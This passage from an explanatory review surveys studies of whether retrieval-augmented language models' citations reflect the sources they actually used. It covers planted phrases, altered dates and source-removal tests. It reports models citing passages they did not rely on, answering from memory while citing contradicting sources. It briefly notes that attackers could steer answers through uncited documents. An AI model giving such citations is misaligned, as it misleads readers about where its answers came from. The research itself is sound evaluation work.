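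Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The model receives two documents. Document 1 states that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and document 2 states that Berlin has the best nightlife. There are at least three ways to arrive at a cited answer:

| How the model got "Berlin" | Cites | Correct citation? | Faithful? | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It read document 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
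| It remembered the answer, then found a document that agrees | 1 | Yes | No | 1 |
| It remembered the answer, then found a document with the word "Berlin" | 2 | No | No | 0 |

The last column assumes that the gold set contains only document 1. Gold matching compares identifiers, so it can detect the error in the last row but can't distinguish the first two rows, where the model's output is identical. Support judging can't distinguish them either, because document 1 supports the claim in both.

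Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the model had the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally influenced the statement. Every faithful citation is therefore correct, but a citation can also be correct when the document had no influence on the statement.

They consider citations unfaithful by design if a system adds them after writing the answer, because such citations can't reflect how the model produced it. In Soni and Demner-Fushman's experiments on ArchEHR-QA, this method had the highest citation F1. The models had the hospital note in their input when they wrote the answers, and a fact like the blocked stent could hardly have come from anywhere else. But a model could take that fact from one sentence of the note and later cite another. It could also take a general claim, such as that medication alone might not clear a blockage, from its training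 instead of the note.

### Planting words in another document

Since the output doesn't show where an answer came from, Wallat and colleagues changed the input. They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions, a dataset of real user questions that Wikipedia can answer. The test had four steps:

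1. The model answered a question from five retrieved documents, with citations.
2. The researchers took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document.
3. The model answered the question again.
4. The researchers checked whether it now cited the altered document for that phrase.

A bare phrase is not evidence for anything, so a model that chooses citations by their content should ignore it. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant to the question but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These percentages count only the cases in which the new answer repeated the phrase (63% to 70% of the total).

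Wallat and colleagues overstate this result when they summarize it as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. The 57% is the share of planted phrases that attracted a citation in a test designed to attract them, so it doesn't measure how many of the model's ordinary citations are post-rationalized. They also had no control condition to show how often the model would have cited the same documents without the planted phrase.

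### The controlled reproduction

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added the control and repeated the test on a smaller open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They told the model to end every sentence with exactly one citation. Then they copied four consecutive words from one of its sentences into another passage and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. They added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an episode of a Batman TV series. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the article was still available.

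They define the attributable rate as the difference that the planted words make:

$$\text{Attributable rate} = P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{no words planted})$$

In their main test, they alter a passage that the model was given but did not cite for that sentence. The control rate is then zero by construction, because removing the planted words restores the original input, and the model, run without randomness, gives its original answer again.

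The control matters more for passages that the answer already cites for a different sentence. If any citation of the altered passage counts, the base model cited it in 79% to 90% of cases with the planted words and in 100% without them. The second figure is 100% because the researchers had selected passages that the answer cited. The attributable rate is therefore negative, so the high raw rate does not show widespread post-rationalization. Counting only citations for the sentence in question gives an attributable rate of 11% to 20%.

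The table shows the attributable rates in the main test, in percent. Natural Questions, QAMPARI and HAGRID are based on Wikipedia, while RAGTruth uses other web text. The last three columns are search agents that other researchers trained from the same base model:

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
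| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan describe the base model's rate as roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia datasets. This is right for two of the three, but the rate on QAMPARI is one in eleven. All the rates are far below Wallat and colleagues' 57%, but the two studies used different models and different rules. Qwen had to drop its original citation to cite the altered passage, whereas Command R+ could cite both.

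The agents were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded them when an automatic check found their final answer correct. None was measurably more faithful than the base model. R-Search was worse on all four datasets, though the difference was statistically clear only on RAGTruth, where it was 3.0 points. The lack of improvement is unsurprising because the reward did not depend on which passage an agent cited.

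The result doesn't rule out a modest benefit, because the study could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or larger, and seven points is half the base model's rate on Natural Questions. Khan and Bhuyan also gave every model the same five passages and turned off the agents' own search, so the agents might cite differently in normal use.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the planting results can be read another way. The planted words are in the altered passage, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Most of the citations that the test identifies are also incorrect, like the plot summary in the Batman case, and gold matching would reject those too. The test is good evidence that models sometimes choose citations by matching words. Some of their correct citations probably come about in the same way, but the test doesn't measure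 how many.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found signs of such matching inside another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it short factual questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other to see which of them changed the model's tendency to add a citation. Much depended on whether the entity in the question also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences, so the decision to cite may run alongside the answering process instead of following from it. This is suggestive, but they studied one model with one document at a time, and did not trace how it produced the answers themselves.

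### Changing a fact in the source

A more direct test changes the source so that it contradicts the model's memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, chose a number, usually a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. The model had relied on the passages if it gave the false number, and had answered from memory if it repeated the original.

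When the altered passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B repeated that year, writing that Apple released the phone on June 29, 1967. When they dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the model wrote that the empire began in 1037, but still cited two of the altered passages.

These are the results on ASQA, the dataset of ambiguous factual questions, for claims where the model gave one number or the other:

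| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

Models cited remembered claims about as often as other claims, so a citation did not indicate that the model had used the passages. The percentages in the first column are less reliable. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of claims from memory was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off, but a model that rejects an absurd date may still have read the passage. Small details of the method also affect the percentages. In an earlier version, Abbas and colleagues left the original dates in the passages' titles, which more than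 doubled the rate for this model, to 18.7%. The largest model they tested has 14 billion parameters, so the figures provide little evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether entailment models could identify the claims that came from memory, and they did no better than chance. Their explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a source that agrees with it. That may well explain ordinary use, but in this experiment the cited passages contradicted the remembered dates. A careful reader would have noticed the contradiction, but the entailment models, which are small, apparently missed the changed number. Gold matching would also have failed to detect it, because editing a passage doesn't change its identifier.

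Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number for 220 of the claims, but it still followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases (87%). A model that can produce an answer from memory can therefore still rely on the source. When memory and source agree, as they usually do, both may contribute to the answer, so it may have no single origin.

### Removing a source

Another kind of test removes a source and checks whether the answer changes. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, built a system that scores this separately from whether the citations match the gold evidence. It uses HotpotQA, gives the model ten retrieved documents, and lets it cite up to two. The citation score is an F1 between the titles of the cited documents and the gold ones. To measure influence, the system removes one document at a time and generates the answer again:

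$$\text{Influence} = 0.8 \times \text{change in the answer's words} + 0.2 \times \text{change in its citations}$$

Both changes range from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). A document counts as influential if its score is at least the median of the ten scores or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher.

On 7,405 questions, the mean citation F1 was 71.6%, and 53.5% of the answers were correct. Faizan and Alharthi turned off the influence test for this evaluation because it takes about eleven model runs per question, so they can't say how often citations and influence disagree.

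In one worked example, the model was asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It answered correctly and cited exactly the two gold documents, for an F1 of 1. According to the influence scores, one of the cited documents had little effect, while seven uncited ones were influential.

This is weak evidence of a gap. With the median as the cutoff, at least five of the ten documents count as influential unless the fixed minimum excludes some of them. The model can cite only two, so at least three uncited documents will usually be labeled influential, whatever the model did. The mean influence score in the example was 0.97. If that is the average over all ten documents, even the supposedly weak one scored at least 0.65. Removing almost any document seems to have changed nearly all of the answer's wording, but wording can change without the content changing.

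### When the same fact appears twice

Removal tests have a more basic limit when several sentences report the same fact. In the earlier dialysis example, note sentences 1 and 3 both report a potassium of 7.1. Removing sentence 1 would leave the answer unchanged because the model can read sentence 3, but the model may still have used sentence 1 when it was there.

Yuan and colleagues, whose re-scoring of citations dealt with copies like these, also measured their effect on removal tests. They gave four models six pages of a long document, including the page with the gold evidence and a page that repeated the fact. They covered the gold evidence with a gray box, and then every copy they had found. (For the text-only model, they replaced the lines with a marker.) The table covers the questions that each model had answered correctly with nothing covered:

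| Model | Questions | Still correct, gold evidence covered | Still correct, all copies covered | Correct after the first, wrong after the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% | 55% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% | 46% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% | 41% |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | 25 | 76% | 20% | 56% |

In 41% to 56% of cases, covering only the gold evidence would suggest that the answer did not depend on it, although the model needed the fact from somewhere in the document. Covering random text of the same area changed at most about 10% of answers, so the gray boxes themselves don't explain the effect. The samples are small, and Yuan and colleagues chose questions that had copies, so the percentages don't apply to documents in general. Some answers also stayed the same under the full covering because the value was still visible in a chart or logo.

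Even covering every copy doesn't show which one the model used. If an answer fails only when both potassium sentences are covered, it depended on the potassium value, but the model could have taken that value from sentence 1, sentence 3 or both. The test therefore can't show whether a citation to sentence 1 is faithful.

A model can still supply a fact from memory after the document stating it is removed. Without document 1, it will still answer that the capital of Germany is Berlin, whether or not it relied on the document before. This helps explain why removing single passages worked poorly when Abbas and colleagues used it to identify claims from memory. It scored between 0.54 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing a fact in the document works better because the model has to choose between the new value and the one it remembers, but ordinary questions seldom involve such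 a conflict.

### Does it matter to the reader?

A reader who only wants to verify a claim needs a source that supports it, whether or not the model used that source. People also look up references for things they already know, and those references are still useful. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes corroborative attributions, which point to a source that supports a statement, from contributive attributions, which point to a source that helped produce it.

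For a single claim, Abbas and colleagues go too far in objecting that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce. A statement in the hospital note that sludge blocked the stent is good evidence of a blocked stent, however the model came to cite it.

Their objection is stronger when sources disagree. A model that starts from a remembered answer and looks for support may skip a document that contradicts that answer. A reader who checks the citation will find it correct and never learn about the other document. If the annotators marked the contradicting evidence, gold matching can reveal the omission, because it lowers the answer's citation recall.

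Faithfulness matters most to people who need to predict what the model will do. Suppose a hospital replaces a dosing guideline, and a model cites the new version but gives the old dose from memory. Its citations may have been correct for months before the change, so earlier scores would not have revealed the problem. Faithfulness also matters to someone trying to fix a wrong answer, because correcting the cited document won't help if the error came from memory or from a document the model didn't cite. Faizan and Alharthi add the security concern that an attacker could steer an answer through retrieved documents the model doesn't cite.

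Whether the model relied on the source also matters to readers who can't judge the source themselves. Wallat and colleagues point to legal research and medical questions, where checking a citation can require expertise. A patient who can't follow a paper on drug interactions may take the citation as a sign that the answer came from the paper. If the model answered from memory, that trust is misplaced even when the answer is right.

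An evaluator can adapt Abbas and colleagues' test to the documents a system will use. In a set of test notes, the evaluator would change a lab value or dose by a plausible amount everywhere it appears, then check whether the answer changes with it. An answer that keeps the old value while citing the altered sentence is unfaithful, even if its citation F1 is 1.
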